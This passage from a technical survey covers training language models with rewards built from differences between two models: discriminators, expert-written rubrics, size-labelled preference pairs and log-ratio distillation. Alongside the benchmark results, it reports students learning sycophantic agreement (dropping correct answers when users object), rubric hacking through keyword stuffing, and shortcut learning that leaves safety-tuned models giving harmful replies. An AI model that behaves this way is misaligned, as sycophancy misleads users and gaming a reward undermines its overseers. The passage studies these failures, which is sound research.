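Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a paper from Meta, worked out what the ideal discriminator learns. The Bradley–Terry loss compares the expert's answers with a set of losing answers, or negatives. Let negative(x) be the probability of answer x in that set. For a given prompt, the best possible score is

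D(x) = log[expert(x)/negative(x)] + constant.

To see why, take two possible answers, A and B. The discriminator sees A as the expert's answer and B as the negative with probability expert(A) · negative(B). It sees the reverse with probability expert(B) · negative(A). The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins matches how often A actually wins, which requires

D(A) − D(B) = log{[expert(A) · negative(B)] / [expert(B) · negative(A)]}.

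The log density ratio satisfies this condition for every pair of answers, so it is the ideal score. It depends on the negatives as much as on the expert, so if the negatives come from the current student, each update to the student changes what the reward should be.

In an example by Ma and colleagues, the expert gives answer A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the student does the opposite. The ideal gap in reward is

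D(A) − D(B) = log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77.

Now suppose that recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time, and that half of the negatives come from them. The negatives then contain A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65, and the gap falls to

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01.

The discriminator still prefers A, but it reacts less to the student's latest change. Ma and colleagues built this into the training by keeping 4,096 recent comparisons in a pool and drawing half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from its own new answers. Without the pool, the discriminator would stop training on a mistake whenever the student temporarily stopped making it, even though the student might make it again later.

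The smaller gap would not affect GRPO in this two-answer example, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the gap's size. With many possible answers, the pool changes some gaps more than others, which does affect the student. Ma and colleagues gave the same set of answers to discriminators trained with and without the pool. Their rankings within each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so the two rewards were similar but ranked some answers differently.

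They tested the pool on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three judges and four sets of questions. Compared with ordinary Generative Adversarial Distillation, the pool raised the average score across the questions by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. All 24 comparisons favoured the pool. These comparisons are not independent, since they share prompts and answers, but with three training runs per method, one lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

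The experiment also independently tested the original method, which again beat fine-tuning on average for both students under all three judges. But the margin for the Qwen student was sometimes tiny, such as 42.6 against 42.5 with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge.

The pool also made the discriminator steadier. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy on fresh pairs fell below 50% six times without the pool and once with it. The standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.087 to 0.068. These figures depend on both the student and the discriminator, because each student produced its own negatives.

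### A flat reward when the student matches the expert

Suppose A in Ma and colleagues' example is correct and B is wrong. The ideal reward for a discriminator trained on the current student then changes as the student improves.

| Student's probability of A | Reward for A minus reward for B |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 (same as expert) | 0 |
| 0.9 (better than expert) | −0.81 |

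Once the student matches the expert, the reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, even though the student still gets one in five wrong. If the student becomes more accurate than the expert, wrong answers earn a higher reward than right ones. The reward measures how far the student is from the expert, so it tracks quality only while moving towards the expert improves the student. Wiliński and colleagues also note that their discriminator's signal weakens by construction as the student approaches the demonstrations.

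Drawing negatives from a pool of older answers delays the point at which the reward becomes flat. If the student matches the expert but half of the negatives still come from an earlier version of the student that gave each answer half the time, the reward gap between the two answers is 0.77 instead of 0, which encourages the student to overshoot slightly. The effect should be small in practice because Ma and colleagues' pool covered only the last 16 steps.

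The students were far from a perfect match for GPT-5-Chat. With a perfect match, the discriminator could only guess, but its accuracy on fresh pairs averaged about 90% over the run. Some of the remaining differences may be in quality and others only in phrasing or formatting, and the discriminator's accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

The reward can also become almost flat long before the models match. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a fixed expert score and a fixed average student score, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all the student's answers to a prompt get the same score. This is consistent with the ideal solution, which assumes enough data to see how often each model gives each answer. In real training, each prompt has one expert answer, and the two models rarely produce the same text. The discriminator can lower its loss just by telling the two sources apart, and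 it has to learn to rank the student's answers from patterns across many prompts.

In the run with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, about 8.5% of the groups of eight answers had rewards whose standard deviation was below 15% of the standard deviation of all rewards at that step. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in these groups it turns small errors in the reward into advantages as large as those in other groups.

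Cui and colleagues added a loss term that spreads the eight scores out, then widened the larger gaps before computing advantages. This raised the student's score under Qwen2.5-72B from 48.4 to 50.2 and brought its answers back to an average of 328 tokens, almost exactly the expert's length. It also raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on Math500 from 44.0% to 49.6%, above its level before training. The student therefore did not need the extra length to score highly, and part of the method's weakness came from how it converted scores into updates.

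### Letting the expert grade the answers

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which the expert grades the student's answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For every prompt, the expert reads four of its own answers and eight from the student, then writes 4 to 12 criteria that describe what the student's answers tend to lack. The expert then checks each student answer against each criterion without being told which model wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, and GRPO trains the student on this reward.

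The instructions forbid criteria that reward length, style or agreement with one particular expert answer. The reward still comes from the difference between two models, but the expert decides which parts of that difference count as better, whereas a discriminator uses any difference that helps it tell which model wrote the answer.

Hong and colleagues compared several rewards on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. The expert was GPT-5.2, and the student was Qwen3-4B, which answered without an extended reasoning phase.

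| Source of the reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 24.2% |
| Discriminator | 27.5% |
| One overall grade from the expert | 62.5% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 60.8% |
| Rubric using one expert answer | 47.1% |
| Full rubric method | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 itself | 80.8% |

The discriminator achieved less than a tenth of the full method's gain. Hong and colleagues suggest that the student's mathematics was so far from the expert's that the discriminator could tell them apart immediately, and so learned little about which of the student's attempts were better. The gap was much smaller when the student used extended reasoning and started at 70.4%. The discriminator raised that score to 70.7%, while the rubrics raised it to 75.4%.

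Having the expert give the student's answers a single overall grade, with no rubric, provided about 94% of the improvement. A rubric written without seeing any answers did nearly as well. One based on a single expert answer did worse, perhaps because its criteria penalised other valid solutions. The contrast between the two models' answers helped only a little.

A discriminator needs only the stored answers, but grading requires continued access to the expert, which Hong and colleagues estimate costs about $1,500 in fees for a full training run. Grading also depends on the expert's ability to recognise good work, which is easier to rely on in mathematics than in open-ended conversation.

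In a separate analysis of 3,120 answers to AIME problems, rubric rewards ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time. The expert's average log-probability per token did so 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. This shows that text can be probable under the expert model without being correct. The analysis did not test the log density ratio, which subtracts the base model's log-probability from the expert's.

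Rubrics can be hacked too. Hong and colleagues found formatting tricks and keyword stuffing in fewer than 2% of the student's answers, mainly early in training. Because the criteria are written in plain language, a developer can see which one the student exploited and rewrite that criterion. A rubric can also still reward improvement after the student matches the expert. If both models sometimes fail a criterion, the student still gets a higher reward for meeting it, so the reward can push the student past the expert, provided that the expert can recognise an answer better than its own.

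## Ranking answers by the size of the model that wrote them

Grading every answer with a strong model costs money, and a discriminator needs updating throughout training. A simpler method is to always label the larger model's answer as the better one. This doesn't require evaluating the answers, so the labels are free. The larger model serves as the expert and the smaller one as the base, and their answers usually train a third model, the student.

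### A reward model from synthetic comparisons

In 2023, developers who wanted a helpful chatbot usually paid people to write or compare answers, or copied ChatGPT's answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid both. They used LLaMA, a family of models that could continue a text but had not been trained as assistants. Such a model will answer questions if the prompt begins with a few sample conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. Kim and colleagues assumed that answers tend to be better when the model is larger, the prompt contains more sample conversations, or those conversations are better written.

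Their procedure had five steps:

1. Let a language model write 10,000 user requests, starting from a few examples.
2. Have five versions of LLaMA answer each request. The assumed order, from best to worst, is the 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written conversations, the same model with five standard ones, the 13-billion model with three, the 7-billion model with three, and the 7-billion model with one.
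3. Form pairs from the five answers and mark the higher-ranked answer in each pair as the better one.
4. Discard pairs whose label looks wrong.
5. Train a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the remaining pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Step 4 used two filters. The first removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know", along with pairs in which the supposedly better answer was suspiciously short, since very short answers are often sampling failures. Keeping only pairs with a longer winner would have taught the reward model to prefer longer answers, so the filter also accepted a shorter winner if its length exceeded the average minus half a standard deviation. The second filter was another reward model, trained on about 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It kept only the pairs that it ranked the same way as the label. Stack Exchange users vote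 on answers, so the data did reflect some human judgment. About 13,000 pairs remained, out of as many as 100,000 that the rankings could have supplied.

Kim and colleagues tested the reward model on human comparisons of helpfulness that it had not seen.

| Source of the judgment | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 59.4% |
| Synthetic pairs without the first filter | 55.5% |
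| Synthetic pairs without the second filter | 63.3% |
| Stack Exchange pairs alone | 63.7% |
| Synthetic pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
| 11,738 human comparisons | 65.2% |
| 43,835 human comparisons | 71.8% |

Without the first filter, the reward model was less accurate than choosing the longer answer, so the ranking rule was not enough on its own. With both filters, the reward model did as well as one trained on almost 12,000 human comparisons. Kim and colleagues describe this as 90% of the performance obtained with the full human dataset. If we count only the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, the figure is about 70%.

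In simulated conversations, the 30-billion-parameter model wrote four answers at each turn and the reward model picked the best. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate about 20,000 of these conversations and was then trained further with PPO on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty.

On 80 test questions, human raters preferred the new model to Alpaca, which had learned from an OpenAI model's answers, in 55.0% of comparisons, and to Dolly-v2, which had learned from human-written answers, in 58.8%. Vicuna, which had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, was better than the new model, which won 25% of those comparisons and tied another 25%. The reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 31.5% to 38.0%, but accuracy on a small honesty test fell from 65.6% to 62.3%.

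The prompt mattered more than model size in the ranking rule. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model with the carefully written prompt beat Alpaca in 52 of 160 comparisons, while the 30-billion-parameter model with the standard prompt beat it in 39. A rule based on size alone would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

### Improving a student with two weaker models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a student model can improve by learning from the difference, or delta, between two answers, even if both are worse than what it already writes. They tuned the student directly on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. The only reward is therefore the implicit one, whereas Kim and colleagues fit a separate reward network.

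Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, note that the reward implied by these labels is again the log density ratio, here between the two models that wrote the answers. Putting this ratio into the formula for the optimal model gives the target of ordinary DPO:

target(x) ∝ student(x) · [larger(x) / smaller(x)]^(1/β).

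Only the ratio matters, so neither model has to write good answers. AlignGraft's target for image models has the same form, with the strength w in place of 1/β.

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on the number of bold headings in an answer, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
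| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation reduced the student's number of headings towards three. Training on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two taught it that more is better. Because the pairs set no upper limit, it ended up turning almost every word into a heading.

In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the model had written all the preferred answers itself, so none was better than what it could already produce.

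The main test used Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had collected answers from many strong models and paid about $10,000 to have GPT-4o grade them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced all the answers and labels. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Larger model's own score | Smaller model's own score | Student after tuning |
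|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | | 63.0 |

The best weak pair performed as well as the original data. When GPT-4o relabelled that pair's answers, it agreed 80.5% of the time with the rule that ranks the larger model's answer higher. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.9, so relabelling gave no measurable improvement.

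Geng and colleagues tested how much the gap in answer quality matters by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved as the average gap between the paired models' grades grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less, and once they were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. Training the student to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers helped more than training it to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's.

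Two datasets made the student worse, although both had a positive gap. Their preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected answers from the 32-billion or 14-billion one. During training, the student became less likely to produce either answer in a pair. Geng and colleagues suspect this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then unlearns good behaviour.

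### Why a difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler learner than a language model. An input x is a list of d random numbers, and θ\* is a fixed vector of weights. The correct label is 1 if θ\* · x is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A model with weights θ predicts labels by the same rule, with θ in place of θ\*, and its error rate is the angle between θ and θ\* divided by 180°.

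Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel. The average update over all inputs points in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one. The better teacher's weights point closer to θ\*, so this difference always has a positive component along θ\*, however poor both teachers are.

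The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own. Write α for the cosine of the angle between a model and θ\*. Training helps if

(α_better − α_worse) · (1 − α_student²) > α_student · overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the teachers' errors point the same way as the student's. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap is close to zero when d is large. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers would help once d exceeds 2,000.

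The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions. This assumption is weak for language models, which learn from similar texts and may make similar mistakes. The theorem also covers only a limited amount of training, after which the student starts to learn the teachers' errors.

### Use in open training recipes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adopted the method for its Olmo 3 models. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes 200,000 prompts for the reasoning version, with chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Ai2's earlier method needed a judge and a varied pool of models, but few models with openly readable reasoning existed when Ai2 developed Olmo 3.

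A development version with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Training it further to imitate the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while training it to prefer them to the small model's answers raised it to 72.9. Preference tuning raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 58.8% to 66.3%, but lowered it on a test of following precise instructions from 79.7% to 75.2%. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems then reached 74.1 with preference tuning and 71.9 without it, though each figure comes from a single run. Unlike Geng and colleagues, Ai2 used answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, which scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks.

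For the version without extended reasoning, Ai2 combined pairs of answers labelled by model size with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, drawn from the answers of 23 models. Blank and colleagues count 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 longer conversations. Ai2 found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested size-labelled pairs on another reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Pairs from models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters helped about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers. Using larger models to write the chosen answers barely changed results in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but steadily improved results in science and coding.

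In a separate test, all answers came from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and Lee and colleagues chose the pairs by whether the final answers were correct. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when it learned to prefer wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. The gain could also come from some effect of training that has little to do with which answer is better, since it appeared even when the preference was reversed.

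### How label errors enter

Always preferring the larger model's answer unavoidably mislabels some pairs. If that answer is better in 70% of pairs, 30% of the labels are wrong. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, call model size a noisy proxy for the quality of individual answers. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, GPT-4o's judgments differed from about a fifth of the size-based labels.

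If the errors are random, they mostly average out. When 30% of labels are wrong, a Bradley–Terry model that can distinguish the better answer learns to score it log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, higher. If only 10% were wrong, the lead would be 2.20 points. The errors shrink the reward's scale but don't change how it ranks the answers. They also slow learning. The share of correct labels would typically vary by about 5 percentage points around 70% in 100 pairs, but by only half a point in 10,000 pairs, so the majority is almost certain to be right.

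The theorem of Geng and colleagues holds with even more noise. If two randomly chosen teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, they disagree on about 44% of inputs, and about 39% of those pairs have the wrong label, but the student still improves.

Now suppose the errors depend on the topic. The larger model gives the better answer in 85% of pairs on ordinary questions, which make up four fifths of the data, but in only 10% of pairs where the user has made a mistake and needs correcting. The overall figure is still 70%, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. But when the user needs correcting, the labels favour the better answer only 10% of the time, so the reward scores it 2.20 below the worse one (log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20). More data makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

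Labelling errors can also favour a surface feature such as length. Suppose the larger model's answer is better in 70% of pairs but longer in 82%. A perfect judge of quality would agree with 70% of the labels, while someone who always picked the longer answer would agree with 82%. Training that maximises agreement with the labels will therefore favour length over quality whenever the two conflict.

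### Features that reveal the writer

The 82% is a measured figure. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 81.7% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. They also worked out how well any yes-or-no feature predicts the label. If a share p of the larger model's answers has the feature and a share q of the smaller model's does, then a guess based on the feature alone is right with probability

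1/2 + |p − q|/2.

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points predict the label 75% of the time. A bigger dataset doesn't change this, because every pair comes from the same two models. Matching p and q on average isn't enough either, because one model may use more bullet points than the other in mathematics and fewer in programming, and a student can tell the two subjects apart.

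To test the effect, Curci and colleagues had single pairs of models rewrite the answers in a dataset that Ai2 had built from many models' answers and a judge's rankings. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before tuning. Tuning on the original data raised the average by 4.80 points, while tuning on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14. Models learned to reproduce the labels more accurately when tuned on the single-pair data, yet they improved less, which suggests that they had found a shortcut.

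Pairs of OLMo 2 models had no length bias and still gave poor results, so length was not the only possible shortcut. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold type, rated a random answer from the larger model above a random one from the smaller 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs also worked as well as the judged data for tuning a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. In their best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, which removed the shortcut of favoring longer answers. The student models, prompts and pairs also differed, and no experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

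### Safety training with mixed sources

Shortcuts can do more damage in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only the source of the answers. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the reply the worst harm rating.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Harmful replies, average of six models | Range |
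|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the original dataset | Student's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's | Student's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of six similar models, by a reward model | Worst of the six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Human-preferred answer from the original dataset | Human-rejected answer from the same dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of eleven models, by a reward model | Worst of the eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
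| Student's own best, by a reward model | Student's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

The results in the table differ more sharply by how the pairs were labeled than by whether the data came from several models, which is the cause Wang and colleagues propose. In each of the three worst datasets, the chosen answers always came from one source and the rejected answers from another. When a reward model chose from a pool, the same model's answers could be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, and the students gave harmful replies about half as often.

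The two datasets with human-preferred answers give the cleanest comparison because they share the same chosen answers. Replacing the rejected answers with the student's own raised the rate of harmful replies from 26% to 57%. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly, so the student could fit the labels without learning much about safety. The source of the data made almost no difference on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would miss the problem.

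### Traits that pass from the larger model to the student

Training on size labels can also give a model a trait that does not appear in the data. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions and followed each correct answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned its answer 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% afterwards.

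Training on the size-labelled pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 students, each tuned on a different pair of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the student gave way.

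Yet the data contained almost no conversations of this kind. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in only 11 examples, none of which showed the behaviour. The chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. The difference between the two models is apparently spread across thousands of ordinary answers that each look harmless.

Geng and colleagues had seen a similar effect in safety. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted one family of attacks on its safety training 49% of the time, while the 1.5B model did so 78% of the time. The student's resistance fell from 88% to 62% after it learned to prefer the larger model's answers. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 69%, so the pair of models explains only part of the drop.

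### What filtering and other pairings repair

Removing known cues from the training pairs does little to stop the student from picking up unwanted traits. Wang and colleagues trained a student on human-preferred answers paired with its own, and it gave harmful replies 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs of equal relevance. With 100 test requests, any of these differences could be due to chance. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to sycophancy, with little effect. Lee and colleagues instead had a judge pick the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in reasoning quality, and training on these worked at least as well on reasoning tasks as training on all 16,500. This saves computation, but they didn't measure whether the student picked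 up unwanted traits.

When the same model writes both answers in a pair, the writer's identity cannot predict the label. Wang and colleagues trained their safest students on such pairs. The method needs a reward model or a judge to decide which answer is better, a step that size labels were meant to avoid, and any bias in that judge remains in the labels.

Developers can use more than two models without needing a judge to label the answers. Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by their benchmark results. Three of four student models improved more than with the average single pair, but all four remained well below their results with judged data. Sun and colleagues trained a separate set of small weight changes on each of several pairs, then merged the sets. On reasoning benchmarks, merging the sets from three pairs improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model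 by 6.8 points on average, 2.1 more than the best single pair. Training once on the combined data gave worse results than the best pair alone, so the benefit of using several pairs depends on how developers combine them.

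## Computing the reward from two language models' probabilities

Size labels record only which of two models wrote an answer. A developer who can run both models can compute the log density ratio directly, without a reward network, for any answer, even one that neither model wrote. The log ratio is a sum with one term for each token. Most work on this approach extends on-policy distillation, a common way of training small language models.

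### Distillation as reinforcement learning

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the developer runs the expert on it to get the expert's probability for each token. Training makes a token more likely if the expert's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower. As with the discriminator for GPT-5-Chat, the student learns from its own text, including its mistakes, but it gets a score for every token instead of one for the whole answer.

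Formally, training minimises KL(q ‖ expert), where q is the student:

−KL(q ‖ expert) = average of [log expert(x) − log q(x)] under q.

Yang and colleagues pick any base model and subtract log base(x) from both terms in the bracket, which changes nothing:

−KL(q ‖ expert) = average of log[expert(x)/base(x)] under q − KL(q ‖ base).

The right-hand side is the KL-penalized reinforcement learning objective J, with the log density ratio as the reward and β = 1. Ordinary distillation is therefore reinforcement learning on this reward, for any choice of base model.

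For a language model, this reward is a sum over the tokens:

log[expert(x)/base(x)] = Σ log[expert(token | earlier text) / base(token | earlier text)].

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually gives one reward after the last token, and training must divide credit for it among thousands of tokens. Here, each token has its own reward term. Strictly, a token should also get credit for all later terms, because it influences the text that follows. Current implementations count only the token's own term, so they don't penalize a token for leading the student into text to which the expert assigns low probability.

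*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Reinforcing the tokens that the expert favours can raise or lower the student's success rate, depending on whether those tokens help the student. For example, the expert may start with a step that it can complete but the student cannot. The paper proposes weighting each token by its effect on the student's expected reward.

### Going past the expert

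Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number λ, which is 1/β in the earlier notation:

maximise λ · average of log[expert(x)/base(x)] − KL(q ‖ base).

The best student then satisfies

log q(x) = λ · log expert(x) + (1 − λ) · log base(x) + constant.

The multiplier works like the strength w that Jin and colleagues used for image models: values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the base and the expert, and values above 1 extrapolate past the expert. In the earlier example with three outputs, the student's probabilities would be:

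| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% |
| 1 (expert) | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | 14.6% | 27.6% | 57.8% |
| 1.5 | 10.4% | 24.6% | 65.0% |

To test extrapolation, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-4B without its extended reasoning mode, one on mathematics and one on programming. They used the trained copies as experts and the original model as both base and student. Distillation took 50 steps. The scores are averages over four high-school mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

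| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Expert | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Expert after longer training | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Student of that expert, λ = 1 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| Student of that expert, λ = 1.25 | 52.2 | 64.3 |

With λ = 1, the student essentially matched the expert in accuracy and answer length. With λ below 1, its accuracy and answer length fell between those of the base and the expert. A λ of 1.25 beat the expert in both subjects, but at 1.5 training could become unstable and scores could fall. Answers also kept getting longer as λ rose above 1. Yang and colleagues suspect that training pushes the student towards a few tokens whose ratios happen to be very large, and that the implicit reward is higher for longer answers.

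The lower half of the table compares this gain with the gains from further training. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics expert's score only from 46.0 to 46.9, less than extrapolation achieved in 50 steps. Training the expert for 1,200 steps instead of 500 raised its score to 51.9, about three times the improvement from extrapolation. Extrapolating from this better expert added only 0.3 points in mathematics, although it still added 1.2 in programming. At least in mathematics, extrapolation seems mainly to achieve in fewer steps what longer training of the expert would also achieve.

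Extrapolation also helped when the expert was a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters and a mathematics score of 59.7. With λ = 1.25, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 45.3, compared with 42.6 after ordinary distillation and 35.1 after imitating the expert's answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 25.4, compared with 23.1 after distillation and 13.5 after imitation. Both students stayed far below the expert's score, so "past the expert" here describes only the direction of training.

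### Choosing the right base

The choice of base makes no difference when λ is 1, because the base cancels. Rearranging the objective shows where it matters otherwise:

maximise (λ − 1) · average of log[expert(x)/base(x)] − KL(q ‖ expert).

The student is drawn towards the expert in any case, and the base affects only the extra push. In the experiment with the 30-billion-parameter expert, the base was the small student's own starting version. The ratio then combines two differences:

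log[expert/student's start] = log[expert/expert's earlier version] + log[expert's earlier version/student's start].

Only the first term on the right reflects what the expert learned in reinforcement learning. The other reflects the differences between a large model and a small one, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Suppose the expert gives a word a probability of 0.30 both before and after reinforcement learning, while the small student gives it 0.03. The reward for the word is still log 10, or 2.30. If reinforcement learning raised the expert's probability for another word from 0.10 to 0.30, and the student already gives that word 0.30, its reward is 0, although this is the kind of change worth passing on.

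Yang and colleagues' remedy, called reward correction, is to use the expert's own earlier version as the base. The two words then get rewards of 0 and 1.10. They could not obtain the earlier version of the 30-billion-parameter expert, so they tested the idea with 4-billion-parameter experts they had trained themselves. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, they compared extrapolation using the student's starting version as the base with extrapolation using the 4-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning. The corrected reward gave better average results in both mathematics and programming, but the developer must have the expert's earlier version and run this larger model over every answer.

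In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used the corrected ratio as the main reward rather than as an addition to another reward. They show that the usual distillation reward, the expert's log-probability minus the student's, can encourage a mistake. In one example, a text falsely claims that water cooled below freezing changes "into steam". The expert gives these words a low probability, but the student gives them an even lower one, so the usual reward is positive. The corrected ratio is negative because the expert gives the words a lower probability than its earlier version does. However, Heo and colleagues prepared the text in advance. A student writing its own answers would rarely choose words it gives such a low probability, so the problem should be smaller in real training.

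Heo and colleagues also examined which words the switch affects. In mathematics, the reward rose by at least one point for 57% of uses of "hence" and 55% of uses of "however", and fell by at least one point for 49% of uses of "perhaps". They interpret this as an emphasis on logical connection, but it could equally be a preference for a more assertive style.

The corrected ratio has no natural stopping point when used alone because it doesn't change as the student learns, much like a frozen discriminator. Heo and colleagues therefore apply it only where it has the same sign as the usual reward, after subtracting each one's average. This method beat ordinary distillation in mathematics, science and programming with students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

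A KL penalty that keeps the student near its own starting point is another way to stop it. The target is then

target(x) ∝ student's start(x) · expert(x) / expert's earlier version(x),

which has the same form as AlignGraft's target for image models. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, compared this version with ordinary distillation, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. It gave a larger peak improvement in 12 pairs of expert and student, and the advantage was concentrated in pairs whose expert was smaller than the student. This fits the argument for reward correction, since copying a smaller model wholesale also means copying its weaknesses.

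Even ordinary distillation can benefit from a small expert for a while. In all 25 pairs, accuracy rose at first, and every student trained with an expert smaller than itself peaked above that expert's score. The 14-billion-parameter student peaked at 77.7% with the smallest expert and 87.3% with the largest. Accuracy later fell in some pairs, most clearly with the smallest expert. The reward kept rising in all of those pairs, so a developer would have needed test problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

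### Unreliable peaks in the ratio

A single λ amplifies every token's ratio by the same factor, including the accidental peaks that Yang and colleagues blamed for instability. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, give each token its own multiplier:

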